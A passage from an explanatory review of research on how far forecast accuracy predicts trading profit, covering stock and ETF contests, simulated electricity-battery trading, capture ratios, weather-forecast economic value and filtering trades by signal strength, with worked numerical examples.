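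*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest covering 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. In each of twelve four-week rounds, starting in March 2022, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the hundred, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted the position they would take in each asset. The organisers scored the probabilities for accuracy and the positions by their return relative to risk. Teams submitted both before the prices were known, so nobody could fit a trading rule to the results.

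Makridakis and colleagues found no clear connection between forecasting and investment scores. On average, the best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. Among the top teams, forecasting rank explained about 10% of the variation in investment rank, a correlation of about 0.3.

*Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024) reports that 23.3% of teams beat the organisers' benchmark in forecasting, 28.8% in investment and 6.7% in both. If success in the two were independent, the expected share for both would be 0.233 × 0.288, which is also 6.7%. The entry it describes beat both benchmarks and came fifth of 163 teams in the combined competition, using only moving averages, asset-class averages and a ranking.

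Accurate forecasts could still be valuable to an investor despite the contest's results, because teams were free to choose positions that did not follow from their forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues found only a limited connection between teams' forecasts and their positions. A team might have forecast well and then taken too much risk. Isolating the value of the forecasts would require applying the same trading rule to all of them.

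### Electricity

Researchers on electricity prices have compared forecasts by both accuracy and profit, usually with a simulated battery that charges in cheap hours and discharges in expensive ones. The battery's schedule depends on which hours will be more expensive than others, so the closest equivalent of directional accuracy is whether a forecast ranks the hours correctly by price.

*Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) compared 192 forecasts of the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany. The forecasts came from three families of models: ordinary linear regressions, small neural networks, and regressions with a penalty that removes less useful inputs. Within each family, the models differed in how much past data they used and how they processed it. The test covered 2020 to 2024 and simulated two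 batteries that each held 3 megawatt-hours (MWh). One took an hour to charge and the other took three hours. Each completed one cycle a day, lost a little energy, and cost €11.63 to run for each MWh charged and each MWh discharged.

The table gives the rank correlation between profit and each measure of forecast quality, averaged over rolling one-year periods. A rank correlation uses only the forecasts' rankings.

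| Measure of the forecast | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Mean absolute error | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Rank correlation of forecast and actual prices within the day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Price lost by picking the wrong cheapest and dearest hours | −0.96 | −0.90 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because a one-hour battery earns the difference between the prices in the two hours it picks, so the price difference it misses by picking the wrong hours is almost the same as its lost profit. The within-day rank correlation is more informative because it covers all 24 hours and ignores the size of the price differences, yet still predicts profit far better than either error measure.

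Serafin and Nitka used fewer models but more markets. They forecast day-ahead prices in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024 with seven methods that fitted the same type of regression to different selections of past data. Their battery lost 10% of its energy when charging and another 10% when discharging. They let it trade only if the predicted profit before running costs was at least €50, which was also the assumed cost of each cycle. They note that the true cost is probably closer to €100.

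One method had the smallest root-mean-square error in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year but never earned the highest total profit. Looking only at the top method on each measure exaggerates the disagreement, because some of the profit gaps were tiny. In Germany in 2024, the method earned €20,553, compared with €20,624 for the top earner.

Serafin and Nitka also plotted each method's improvement in profit against its improvement in error, relative to a basic model fitted to the latest two years of data. They saw no correlation in Germany. The correlation was clearer in Spain and New England, but several methods there had smaller errors than the basic model and still earned less.

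Another way to measure the agreement is to compare the models two at a time. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026), a study of battery storage, defines ranking inconsistency as the share of pairs in which the forecast with the smaller error captures less of the available profit. If error and profit were unrelated, the share would be about 50%. Applying the definition to the annual errors and total profits that Serafin and Nitka published gives these results:

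| Market | All seven methods | Without the basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24 of 84 pairs (29%) | 24 of 60 pairs (40%) |
| Spain | 34 of 84 pairs (40%) | 30 of 60 pairs (50%) |
| New England | 26 of 84 pairs (31%) | 21 of 60 pairs (35%) |

When all the methods are included, those with smaller errors usually earned more, even in Germany. Much of this agreement comes from the basic model, which had the largest error in 11 of the 12 cases and earned the least in Germany every year. Without it, error predicts profit only slightly in Germany and not at all in Spain. The plots give a different impression of Germany partly because they use the basic model as the reference point, so they do not show how consistently the other methods beat it.

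Accuracy and profit agreed more closely in a comparison with a wider range of models. Hirsch and Ziel tested seven models on German day-ahead prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. Mean absolute error ranged from €14.7 per MWh for the best models to €69.8 for one that drew past prices at random. When a battery owner maximised expected profit, the models with the best statistical scores also earned the most.

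The order changed when the owner was strongly risk-averse and maximised the average result in the worst cases. A model with a mean absolute error of €16.2 then earned the most, although its estimates of the risk of loss were poorly calibrated. Hirsch and Ziel conclude that total profit is unsuitable for comparing models for a trader who wants to limit risk.

Such a trader also needs to know how uncertain the profit is. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) finds that the quality of battery profit forecasts in Germany and Spain depends on both the forecast price distribution for each hour and how prices in different hours move together. A method that treated the hours as independent overestimated the uncertainty in profit, an error that scoring each hour's price separately would not detect.

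### A study in which better forecasts earned more

Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal (2026), in *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*, found a clear link between small forecast errors and profit from trading with a battery energy storage system (BESS). They simulated trading in Germany's continuous intraday market, where buyers and sellers can trade power for a given hour until shortly before delivery. Their data included every order on the exchange in 2023 and 2024, so the simulated battery traded at prices that were on offer at the time. They charged €0.09 per MWh in exchange fees and €4 per MWh for battery wear.

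The benchmark was a strategy without forecasts, which repeatedly took the most profitable trades available. With forecasts, the battery could wait for better prices. Profits rose by up to 27% for batteries that took two hours to charge and by up to 42% for those that took four, but one-hour batteries earned less with forecasts than without them. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that a battery that takes longer to charge spreads its trades over more hours, which protects it from a single bad forecast. Their simulation ignores the effect of the battery's own orders on later prices, so the gains for the largest batteries may be overstated.

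They also compared forecasts of different quality, from naive benchmarks to perfect foresight. Daily profits were lower when forecast errors were larger, especially when the strategy traded more aggressively on the forecasts. Profits were also lower when forecasts changed a lot from one hour to the next, probably because the strategy had to reverse the battery's earlier trades at a cost.

Hirsch and colleagues contrast this with the weak correlations found by Maciejowska and colleagues and by Serafin and Nitka. They point out that those studies compared models over a whole sample, whereas their own correlations are between errors and profits on individual days. The difference matters, because the two kinds of correlation can point in opposite directions. Here is an invented example:

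| | Error, day 1 | Profit, day 1 | Error, day 2 | Profit, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | €5 | €100 | €15 | €50 |
| Model B | €6 | €110 | €16 | €60 |

Both models earn less on the day when their errors are larger, and the correlation across the four daily results is −0.96. But model B has the larger error and earns more on both days. A strong daily correlation therefore means that a trader should expect to earn less when the forecasts are poor, but the model with the smaller average error may not be the better one to buy.

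*The value of forecasts* (Kath and Ziel, 2018) found that simple trading strategies combined with a decent forecast could have a substantial economic effect in Germany's quarter-hourly electricity markets. A gain over trading without forecasts doesn't show how much the choice of forecast matters, because a trader may be much better off with a forecast than without one and still gain little from choosing between two good ones.

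### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that error measures often measure something the trader does not need. Maciejowska and colleagues changed only the measure of forecast quality and kept the market, period, forecasts and trading rule the same. For the one-hour battery, the strength of the measure's correlation with profit rose from 0.17 to 0.80. The results of Leitch and Tanner and of Moosa and Vaz fit this explanation, because their traders bet on direction and directional accuracy was the better guide to profit.

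Accuracy and profit also tend to agree more when the models differ widely in quality. When models are about equally good, small differences in luck or in the trading rule can change their ranking. This would explain why agreement in Serafin and Nitka's results weakens without the basic model, and why Hirsch and Ziel found good agreement among models whose errors differed by a factor of almost five. In Maciejowska and colleagues' study, the correlation between root-mean-square error and profit for the one-hour battery was −0.40 among the linear regressions but only −0.06 among the penalised regressions, whose forecasts were less diverse.

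Adding more varied models does not always strengthen the correlation, though. Across all 192 forecasts it was −0.17, weaker than among the linear regressions alone. The neural networks had the smallest errors but earned no more than the other families, while the penalised regressions tended to earn the most. These differences between families hid some of the agreement between accuracy and profit within them.

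Trading rules vary so much that profits are hard to compare across studies. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), a review, notes that researchers have no standard procedure for measuring the economic effect of forecasts, in electricity or in forecasting generally. Maciejowska and colleagues' battery had to trade every day, while Serafin and Nitka's could stay idle when the predicted profit was too small. With such a filter, profit depends on the size of the predicted price difference as well as the predicted order of the hours, because a forecast that exaggerates the difference will trigger trades that do not cover their costs.

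The effect of the market itself is harder to judge. Dorfman and McIntosh's simulations isolate one effect, since the same accuracy was worth almost three times as much in soybeans as in corn. But Serafin and Nitka's three electricity markets also differ in how often the battery traded. Dividing total profit by profit per trade shows that the seven methods made only 7 to 16 trades each in New England in 2021. In Germany in 2022, the basic model made about 340. One unusual day could have changed the New England ranking, so a difference between the two markets may be due to chance.

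The number of forecasts in a study can also overstate how much evidence it contains. Maciejowska and colleagues' 192 forecasts came from three families of models and covered the same five years of German prices, including the 2022 energy crisis. Their one-year periods overlap almost completely from one day to the next, so they contain only about five separate years of evidence. The M6 competition had 163 teams but only twelve rounds, and all teams were forecasting the same market. Researchers would need more years, or more markets whose prices do not move together, to tell whether a weak correlation between accuracy and profit is lasting or an accident of the period.

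## What does profit under perfect foresight measure?

Profits from different years or markets are hard to compare because a volatile market gives every trader more to win or lose. The capture ratio adjusts for the profit available but not for the difficulty of earning it.

### Opportunity and predictability

For one-unit trades, profit under perfect foresight depends only on the size of the price moves, not on how predictable their direction is. Suppose two prices rise or fall each day on the toss of a fair coin, one always by €1 and the other always by €10. A trader with perfect foresight would earn €1 a day on the first and €10 a day on the second, but no real forecaster could expect to earn anything on either.

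Perfect-foresight profit rises with volatility. If price changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the average absolute move is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Doubling the volatility therefore doubles perfect-foresight profit. It also doubles the expected profit of a model with the same skill, so the model tested in the more volatile period can earn more even if it is worse. Here is an invented example with 250 trading days in each year:

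| | Model A, calm year | Model B, turbulent year |
|---|---|---|
| Average price move | €1 | €4 |
| Perfect-foresight profit | €250 | €1,000 |
| Gross profit | €50 | €100 |
| Capture ratio | 20% | 10% |

Model B earns twice as much as model A, but A captures twice the share of the profit available under perfect foresight. If each model's chance of being right is unrelated to the size of the price move, A was right about 60% of the time and B about 55%. When both models trade the same prices under the same rule, profit and share of available profit give the same ranking, because both models' profits are divided by the same number.

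The capture ratio should be calculated from total profits, not by averaging daily ratios. With one trade a day, the trader either gains or loses the full size of the move, so every daily ratio is +100% or −100%. If *a* is the accuracy, the average of these ratios is 2*a* − 1, which doesn't depend on the size of the moves. In the earlier ten-day example, this average is 40% for model A and 20% for model B, although B has the higher capture ratio.

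Capture ratios from two periods are not fully comparable, even when calculated correctly, because one period may be harder to predict. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* simulated a battery that traded in Germany's intraday electricity market using the previous day's prices as its forecast. The battery's capture ratio was 13.9 percentage points lower in volatile weeks than in calm ones, despite the same forecasting method.

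The same study shows that a higher capture ratio may come with lower revenue. A battery that only traded electricity earned €1,432 a day, about 100% of its perfect-foresight revenue. A system that also sold reserve capacity to grid operators earned €1,753 a day, or 68% of the €2,573 it could have earned with perfect foresight.

### Adding a lower benchmark

A high capture ratio may owe little to the forecast. Suppose perfect foresight earns €100, a naive rule earns €80, model A earns €88 and model B earns €84. The models' capture ratios are 88% and 84%, which look similar. But a forecast could add at most €20 to the naive rule's profit, and A adds €8 of it while B adds €4:

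share of available improvement = (model's profit − naive profit) / (perfect-foresight profit − naive profit)

The shares are 40% for A and 20% for B. Both measures rank A first, because they always give the same ranking when the benchmarks are the same. But the second also shows that A's forecasts are worth twice as much as B's to someone who could use the naive rule for free.

The order can change when the models trade in different markets. Suppose model C earns €76 in a market where perfect foresight earns €100 and the naive rule earns only €40. C's capture ratio of 76% is lower than A's, but C achieves 60% of the available improvement over the naive rule.

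For bets on direction, a natural naive rule is to predict a rise every day. In the earlier five-day example, the model earned the same as this rule, so its share of the available improvement was zero despite a capture ratio of 25%. A coin toss would be an easier benchmark to beat. Its expected profit is zero before costs, so the share of improvement over it equals the capture ratio.

### Relative economic value in weather forecasting

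Meteorologists call the share of available improvement "relative economic value". Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, used it to assess forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and the fraction that predict an event gives the event's probability. By standard measures of skill, an ensemble of 50 forecasts was only slightly better than an ensemble of 10, but it was substantially more valuable to a range of users.

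Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives relative economic value from the case of a user who can pay a cost *C* to protect against bad weather, and who loses *L* if bad weather arrives and they haven't protected against it. Without a forecast, the user knows only how often bad weather happens, so they either always protect or never do, whichever is cheaper on average. With a perfect forecast, the user pays for protection only when bad weather is coming. Relative economic value is the saving from the actual forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one.

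Suppose a road freezes on 20% of nights, and each freeze costs €100 if nobody has gritted the road. A forecast predicts 80% of the freezes and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other nights. The table shows average expenses per night for users who pay different amounts for gritting.

| Cost of gritting | No forecast | Actual forecast | Perfect forecast | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
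| €5 | €5.00 | €5.20 | €1.00 | −5% |
| €10 | €10.00 | €6.40 | €2.00 | 45% |
| €20 | €20.00 | €8.80 | €4.00 | 70% |
| €50 | €20.00 | €16.00 | €10.00 | 40% |
| €75 | €20.00 | €22.00 | €15.00 | −40% |

The forecast is equally accurate in every row, but its value ranges from −40% to 70%. A negative value means the user would do better to ignore the forecast, as Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*. In this model, a yes-or-no forecast is worth most to a user whose ratio of cost to loss equals the frequency of the event. Its value to that user always equals the Kuipers score, here 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7.

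Real forecasts show similar variation. Richardson examined ECMWF's five-day-ahead forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day during the winter of 2001–02. For users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3, a single forecast delivered up to 40% of the value of a perfect one, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing.

This framework also connects profit to the Brier score. The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a forecast improves on the Brier score of always forecasting the event's long-run frequency. It equals the relative economic value for a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A trader is more like a single user, with one set of costs and payoffs. For rain of more than 20 mm in a day, the ECMWF ensemble had a Brier skill score of 0.06, but its relative economic value was about 0.6 for the users who benefited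 most. A model with a better Brier score can therefore be worth less to a particular trader.

### How much battery revenue depends on a forecast?

In *Price Information Is Not Enough*, Le Roux-Tardif (2026) measured how much a battery could earn with no information about the current day. The simulated battery could store 2 MWh, charge or discharge at 1 MW, and return 85% of the energy put into it. It traded at French day-ahead prices on 939 days between January 2024 and July 2026. With perfect foresight it earned €61,100 a year. When the owner knew only the average price for each hour in that month of the year, it earned €47,500, or 78% as much. A four-hour battery with the same limited information earned 80% of what it would have with perfect foresight.

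About four fifths of the revenue therefore came from the usual daily pattern of prices, leaving €13,600 a year for a forecast to add. The 78% may be slightly too high, because Le Roux-Tardif calculated each average from all the other days in the sample, including later days a trader could not have seen. The simulation also left out battery wear, and the naive rule may do worse in countries where prices follow a less regular pattern.

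The French results show how misleading a capture ratio can be without a lower benchmark. Le Roux-Tardif created artificial forecasts by adding random noise to the true prices. With noise of €40 per MWh, the typical error was about the same as that of the average prices. An owner who traded on this forecast would have earned about €31,000 a year, a capture ratio of 51%, which makes the forecast look moderately useful. But the owner would have earned about €16,500 more by trading on the average prices. That shortfall is 121% of the gap between the profit from using the averages and the profit under perfect foresight.

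The losses are this large because an owner who misidentifies the cheap and expensive hours may buy at a high price and sell at a low one, and the battery trades at full power however uncertain the forecast is. A forecast was worth using only if its typical error was no more than €10 to €20 per MWh, a quarter to a half of the error of the averages. With more realistic noise that persisted from one hour to the next, the loss at a typical error of €40 was somewhat smaller, at 98% of the available improvement.

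In *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, good forecasts captured almost all the revenue available in Germany's intraday market, while the previous day's prices captured only a third. The study measured how well each forecast ordered prices with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. To calculate it, take every pair of periods in a day and subtract the share that the forecast puts in the wrong order from the share it puts in the right order. A score of 1 means that the whole order is right, and random orderings average 0. These are the results for 2023 to 2025:

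| Forecast | Mean absolute error per MWh | Kendall's τ | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for the next 8 hours, day-ahead prices after that | €1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Based on day-ahead prices | €2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Machine learning | €2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Previous day's prices | €30.10 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

The study concludes that the order of prices matters more than the size of the errors. These four forecasts can't show whether that is true, because ranking them by error or by rank correlation gives the same order as ranking them by revenue. The previous day's prices also seem to be an unusually weak benchmark. Their rank correlation of zero is surprising in a market with a daily pattern. In France, even monthly averages had an average rank agreement of 0.82 with actual prices.

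Stronger evidence comes from 24,000 simulations with artificial forecasts. Forecasts captured at least 97% of perfect-foresight revenue when their Kendall's τ was above a threshold between 0.85 and 0.95. The threshold depends on the kind of mistakes a forecast makes. The main simulations mixed true prices with noise in a way that made the forecasts less variable than the prices, so the battery traded cautiously. When the forecasts were as variable as the true prices, the threshold rose to between 0.95 and 0.99.

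Commercial forecasts also don't typically reach capture ratios above 99%. *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) replaced perfect foresight with forecasts from a commercial provider for May 2024. Revenue fell by about 7% in the day-ahead auction and about 34% in the intraday auctions. The mean absolute errors were 10.65 and 14.94, several times those of the three good forecasts in the German study.

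### Is the order of prices enough?

A battery that loses energy makes a profit only if the selling price is far enough above the buying price to cover the loss. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* argues that a battery's decisions depend primarily on the order of prices, and that any change to the forecast prices that preserves their order leaves the decisions the same. The second claim cannot be exactly right for a battery with losses. Suppose a battery has a round-trip efficiency of 90%, and its owner buys 1 MWh for €50, leaving 0.9 MWh to sell. The break-even selling price is €50 / 0.9, or €55.56 per MWh. Selling at €52 brings in €46.80, a loss of €3.20, while selling at €80 brings in €72, a gain of €22, even though the order of the two prices is the same in both cases.

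Knowing the difference between the prices is not enough either. Buying at €0 and selling at €2 gives the same difference as buying at €50 and selling at €52, but the first trade gains €1.80 because the lost energy cost nothing. The battery in the German study was also about 90% efficient and had a wear cost of €4 per MWh, so its owner needed to know whether a trade would cover its losses.

Le Roux-Tardif proves a more careful version of the claim for a simplified battery with no limits on its charge level during the day. The best schedule pairs the most expensive period with the cheapest, the second most expensive with the second cheapest, and so on. It includes a pair only if the selling price is greater than the buying price divided by the round-trip efficiency. Two forecasts therefore produce the same schedule if they give the same order of prices and the same profitable pairs.

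In practice, most of the value comes from the order of the prices. Le Roux-Tardif replaced each day's prices with evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 100 in the correct order. With only this information, the full simulated battery achieved 90% of the available improvement. In another test, swapping the day's lowest and highest prices in an otherwise perfect forecast reduced revenue by 53% compared with perfect foresight. On a day with 24 hourly prices, that swap produces a mean absolute error of only one twelfth of the day's price range.

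However, rank correlation does not show which mistakes reduce profit most. Suppose prices in three consecutive hours are €10, €12 and €100. Forecast A ranks the first two hours in the wrong order, and forecast B does the same with the last two. Each gets two of the three pairs right, so Kendall's τ is 0.33 for both. A lossless battery that follows A buys at €12 and sells at €100, earning €88 of the possible €90, a capture ratio of 98%. If it follows B, it buys at €10 and sells at €12, earning €2, a capture ratio of 2%.

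This is the difference between accuracy and size-weighted accuracy again, applied to pairs of hours. Kendall's τ is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of pairs in the right order, assuming no ties. Le Roux-Tardif proposes weighting each pair by the difference between its two prices:

spread-weighted rank score = 2 × size-weighted accuracy over all pairs − 1

In the three-hour example, the score is 98% for A and 2% for B, the same as their capture ratios. The two measures usually won't match exactly, because a battery trades only some of the pairs. The score also doesn't account for whether a trade covers its energy losses. Le Roux-Tardif recommends reporting it alongside simulated revenue.

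Which pairs of hours matter depends on the battery. Hirsch and Ziel show that a forecast for a one-hour battery needs to identify only the cheapest and most expensive hours, so it can be very inaccurate for all the others and still earn the maximum profit. The same forecast can do very badly for a battery that trades over two or four hours. A capture ratio of 100% for one battery is therefore weak evidence that the forecast would suit another.

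### Choices that change perfect-foresight profit

Perfect-foresight profit depends on the trading rule as well as on prices, so two studies of the same market can report different capture ratios for equally good forecasts. Trading costs are one reason. In the five-day example, a cost of €0.10 per trade reduces both the model's profit and perfect-foresight profit by €0.50, so the capture ratio falls from 25% to 20%. Perfect-foresight profit also depends on whether the trader may stay out of the market. If each trade cost €1.50, a perfect forecaster who had to trade every day would make €0.50 over the five days, while one who traded only on the two largest moves would make €2.

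Limits on position size also change the benchmark. In the French study, doubling the battery's storage from two hours to four raised perfect-foresight revenue by 64%, from €61,100 to €100,100 a year. Commitments to provide other services have a similar effect. The German system sold reserve capacity, so it had to keep energy available for the grid. This requirement, rather than poor forecasting, is why its intraday trading earned only 15–18% of what a battery without such commitments could have earned with perfect foresight.

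Most simulations assume that the trader's own orders do not affect prices. This becomes less realistic as trades get larger, and Hirsch and Ziel note that they would have to account for the effect if their battery held much more than 10 MWh. Suppose power costs €50 per MWh in one hour and €80 in another, and that each MWh traded raises the buying price and lowers the selling price by €0.10. Ignoring energy losses, profit peaks at €1,125, when the trader buys and sells 75 MWh. A simulation with fixed prices would give €2,250 for the same trade, so even a perfect forecaster would have a capture ratio of only 50%.

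More frequent trading raises perfect-foresight profit because the trader can also profit from movements that later reverse. If a price rises by €3 in the morning and falls by €2 in the afternoon, perfect foresight earns €1 from one trade over the whole day but €5 from two half-day trades. If hourly price changes are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, 24 hourly trades earn on average √24 (about 4.9) times as much as one daily trade before costs, but they incur the per-unit trading cost 24 times. Trading frequency also matters for real strategies. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* cites a backtest on 2021 German intraday prices by Schaurecker and colleagues, in which a battery that responded to individual orders earned 14% more than one that updated its plan every minute and 58% more than one that updated it hourly.

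## Does trading only on the strongest signals raise profit?

A trader can act only on forecasts with high signal strength. This often raises accuracy, but it raises profit per trade only if stronger signals also have a higher expected profit. It raises total profit only if the trades it removes would have lost money overall after costs.

To see what a filter does, sort the forecasts by signal strength, keep the strongest, and calculate accuracy and average profit for those that remain. Coverage is the share of forecasts that the filter keeps. Repeating the calculation at several levels of coverage gives a curve for each measure. These are the results for the five-day example used earlier:

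| Minimum signal strength | Coverage | Accuracy | Gross profit per trade | Total gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 100% | €1.00 | €1 |
| 60% | 60% | 67% | €1.00 | €3 |
| 50% | 100% | 60% | €0.40 | €2 |

Accuracy is highest at 20% coverage, but total profit is highest at 60%.

### The limits of a filter

Computer scientists call this problem classification with a reject option, in which a program may decline to classify a case. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk–coverage trade-off. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines risk as the average loss over the accepted forecasts, which is different from the variability of a trader's returns. The loss can be any penalty for a bad forecast. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong direction and 0 for a right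 one, the risk is the error rate. If the penalty is the trading profit with its sign reversed, plotting risk against coverage shows how average profit changes with coverage.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real filters with a perfect one, which accepts every correct forecast before any wrong one. For a model that is right 55% of the time, a perfect filter would have 100% accuracy at any coverage up to 55%. At 80% coverage, its accuracy would be 55/80, or 69%. A filter for price forecasts is unlikely to come close, because much of what moves a price is unknown when the model makes the forecast.

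A more realistic limit depends on how much the chance of being right varies with signal strength. Let *S* be the signal strength, *μ*(*S*) the true chance of being right at that strength, and *φ* the coverage. Let *K* be 1 if the filter keeps a forecast and 0 if it does not. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, show that

gain in accuracy = Cov(*μ*(*S*), *K*) / *φ* ≤ √(Var(*μ*(*S*)) × (1 − *φ*) / *φ*)

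They applied this to two language models that read news headlines about Nasdaq-100 companies and predicted whether each stock would rise or fall in the next trading session. The models were right only 50.3% to 51.8% of the time, and their chance of being right barely varied with signal strength. Keeping only the strongest 10% of forecasts could therefore have raised accuracy by at most about 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on how they extracted the signal strength.

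The same algebra works for profit. If *m*(*S*) is the expected profit at signal strength *S*, then

gain in profit per trade = Cov(*m*(*S*), *K*) / *φ*

A filter therefore raises accuracy but not profit per trade if stronger signals are right more often but have the same expected profit.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a trade has an expected gain *G* if the forecast is right, an expected loss *L* if it is wrong, and a cost *c* in either case. If the forecast is right with probability *p*, the expected net profit is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*. This is positive when

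*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*)

With no costs, this is the break-even accuracy derived earlier, applied to a single trade. When gains and losses are the same size, it simplifies to 50% + *c*/(2*G*), so forecasts must be much more reliable for small moves than for large ones. For a cost of 0.05% per trade, the thresholds are as follows.

| Size of the move | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% |
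| 0.2% | 62.5% |
| 1% | 52.5% |

A trader who uses a 60% cut-off for every trade will accept a 61% forecast of a 0.1% move, which loses 0.028% on average, and reject a 55% forecast of a 1% move, which earns 0.05%. A single cut-off is right only when *G*, *L* and *c* are similar across trades.

"Up" and "down" forecasts may also need different thresholds. Suppose a share will either rise by 1% or fall by 1.5%, and each trade costs 0.1%. Buying is profitable on average when the probability of a rise exceeds (1.5 + 0.1)/2.5, or 64%. Selling short is profitable on average when that probability is below (1.5 − 0.1)/2.5, or 56%. Between the two, the trader should stay in cash. At a 55% probability of a rise, selling short earns 0.025% on average even though a rise is more likely. Filtering by signal strength would always exclude that trade, because the forecast counts as a weak "up".

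Jordà and Taylor derive a general version of this result for a trader who must always be long or short. The most profitable threshold shifts towards buying when the rises add up to more than the falls, and towards selling when the falls add up to more.

Filtering by expected profit avoids the problem of a single cut-off, but the trader must also estimate the sizes of the gain and the loss, and those estimates can be unreliable too. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) finds that an investor does better by choosing shares on the forecast return divided by its standard error than by ignoring the forecast's uncertainty. It also suggests testing whether a share's expected return is significantly larger than the cost of trading it.

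### When high accuracy only reflects low volatility

The strongest signals may come from calm markets, not from better information about returns. The earlier result that predictable volatility makes direction predictable comes from Christoffersen and Diebold's *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* (2006), and it holds as long as the expected return is not zero. If returns are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, then

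probability of a rise = Φ(*m*/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When *m* is positive, a lower *σ* makes a rise more likely.

In the earlier example, a share's expected return was 0.05% every day, but it rose on 54.0% of calm days (standard deviation 0.5%) and only 51.0% of turbulent ones (2%). A model that knows these probabilities predicts "up" every day, and a 52% cut-off keeps only the calm days. If half of the 252 trading days in a year are calm, the risk-free rate is zero and there are no costs, the results are:

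| | Every day | Calm days only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Mean profit per trade | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Standard deviation per trade | 1.46% | 0.50% |
| Total profit over the year | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 0.54 | 1.12 |

The filter raises accuracy and doubles the Sharpe ratio, but profit per trade stays the same and total profit halves. It can still help a trader who can borrow cheaply, because doubling the position on calm days would restore the 12.6% profit with about half the volatility of trading every day.

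The 52% cut-off doesn't help the trader cover costs. If each trade costs 0.04%, the trader keeps an average of 0.01% per trade on both calm and turbulent days. The break-even probability is 52.7% on calm days and 50.7% on turbulent days. The share of correct forecasts is above break-even on both kinds of day, so the cut-off excludes profitable trades on turbulent days. If each trade costs 0.06%, the trader loses money on both kinds of day.

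A filter can even lower profit per trade. Suppose the expected return on turbulent days is 0.10% instead of 0.05%. The probability of a rise on those days is then 52.0%, still below the 54.0% on calm days. Trading only on calm days raises accuracy from 53% to 54% but cuts average profit per trade from 0.075% to 0.05%.

Christoffersen and colleagues' volatility-based direction forecasts had some success by the Brier score, which is evidence that the probabilities were informative. But forecasts can have a better Brier score even if profit per trade is the same at every signal strength, as in the constant-return example.

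### Profit per trade and total profit

Trading only on the strongest signals can reduce total profit by removing too many trades, even when those signals earn more per trade. Suppose 1,000 signals earn an average of €0.04 each before costs, and the strongest 100 earn €0.10 each. Trading on all 1,000 earns €40 before costs, while trading on only the strongest 100 earns €10.

| Cost per trade | Net profit from all 1,000 | Net profit from the strongest 100 |
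|---|---|---|
| €0.03 | €10 | €7 |
| €0.035 | €5 | €6.50 |

The strongest 100 signals earn more per trade at either cost, but they earn more in total only at the higher one. The other 900 signals earn an average of about €0.033 per trade before costs, so trading them as well raises total profit only when the cost per trade is below that amount.

To maximise total profit, a trader should keep lowering the cut-off until the next trade's expected gross profit only just covers its cost. Average profit per trade may then look low, because the weakest trades add almost nothing. A trader with enough capital for only 100 trades should instead choose the 100 with the highest expected profit.

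A small change in trading costs can change which of two models earns more. Suppose model A makes 100 trades that earn €0.10 each before costs, and model B makes 500 that earn €0.05 each. At a cost of €0.03 per trade, B earns €10 and A earns €7. At €0.04, A earns €6 and B earns €5.

### Evidence from cryptocurrency markets

Recent studies of cryptocurrencies show that filtering can raise accuracy considerably without making the trades profitable. In *UQ-LOB*, Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a neural network that forecast the prices of seven cryptocurrencies 5, 10 and 15 seconds ahead. The regression version predicted the size of the price change and its uncertainty, and the classification version gave the probabilities of a rise, a fall or little change.

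They filtered the regression forecasts by the predicted change divided by its predicted standard deviation. For normally distributed price changes, this ratio ranks forecasts in the same order as signal strength, so it can also favour calm periods. They filtered the classification forecasts by the highest of the three probabilities.

Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted rises that were correct with the share of actual rises that the model predicted. The table shows the average of the scores for rises and falls.

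| Horizon and version | All forecasts | Strongest 50% | Strongest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, regression | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 5 seconds, classification | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 10 seconds, regression | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 10 seconds, classification | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 15 seconds, regression | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 15 seconds, classification | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

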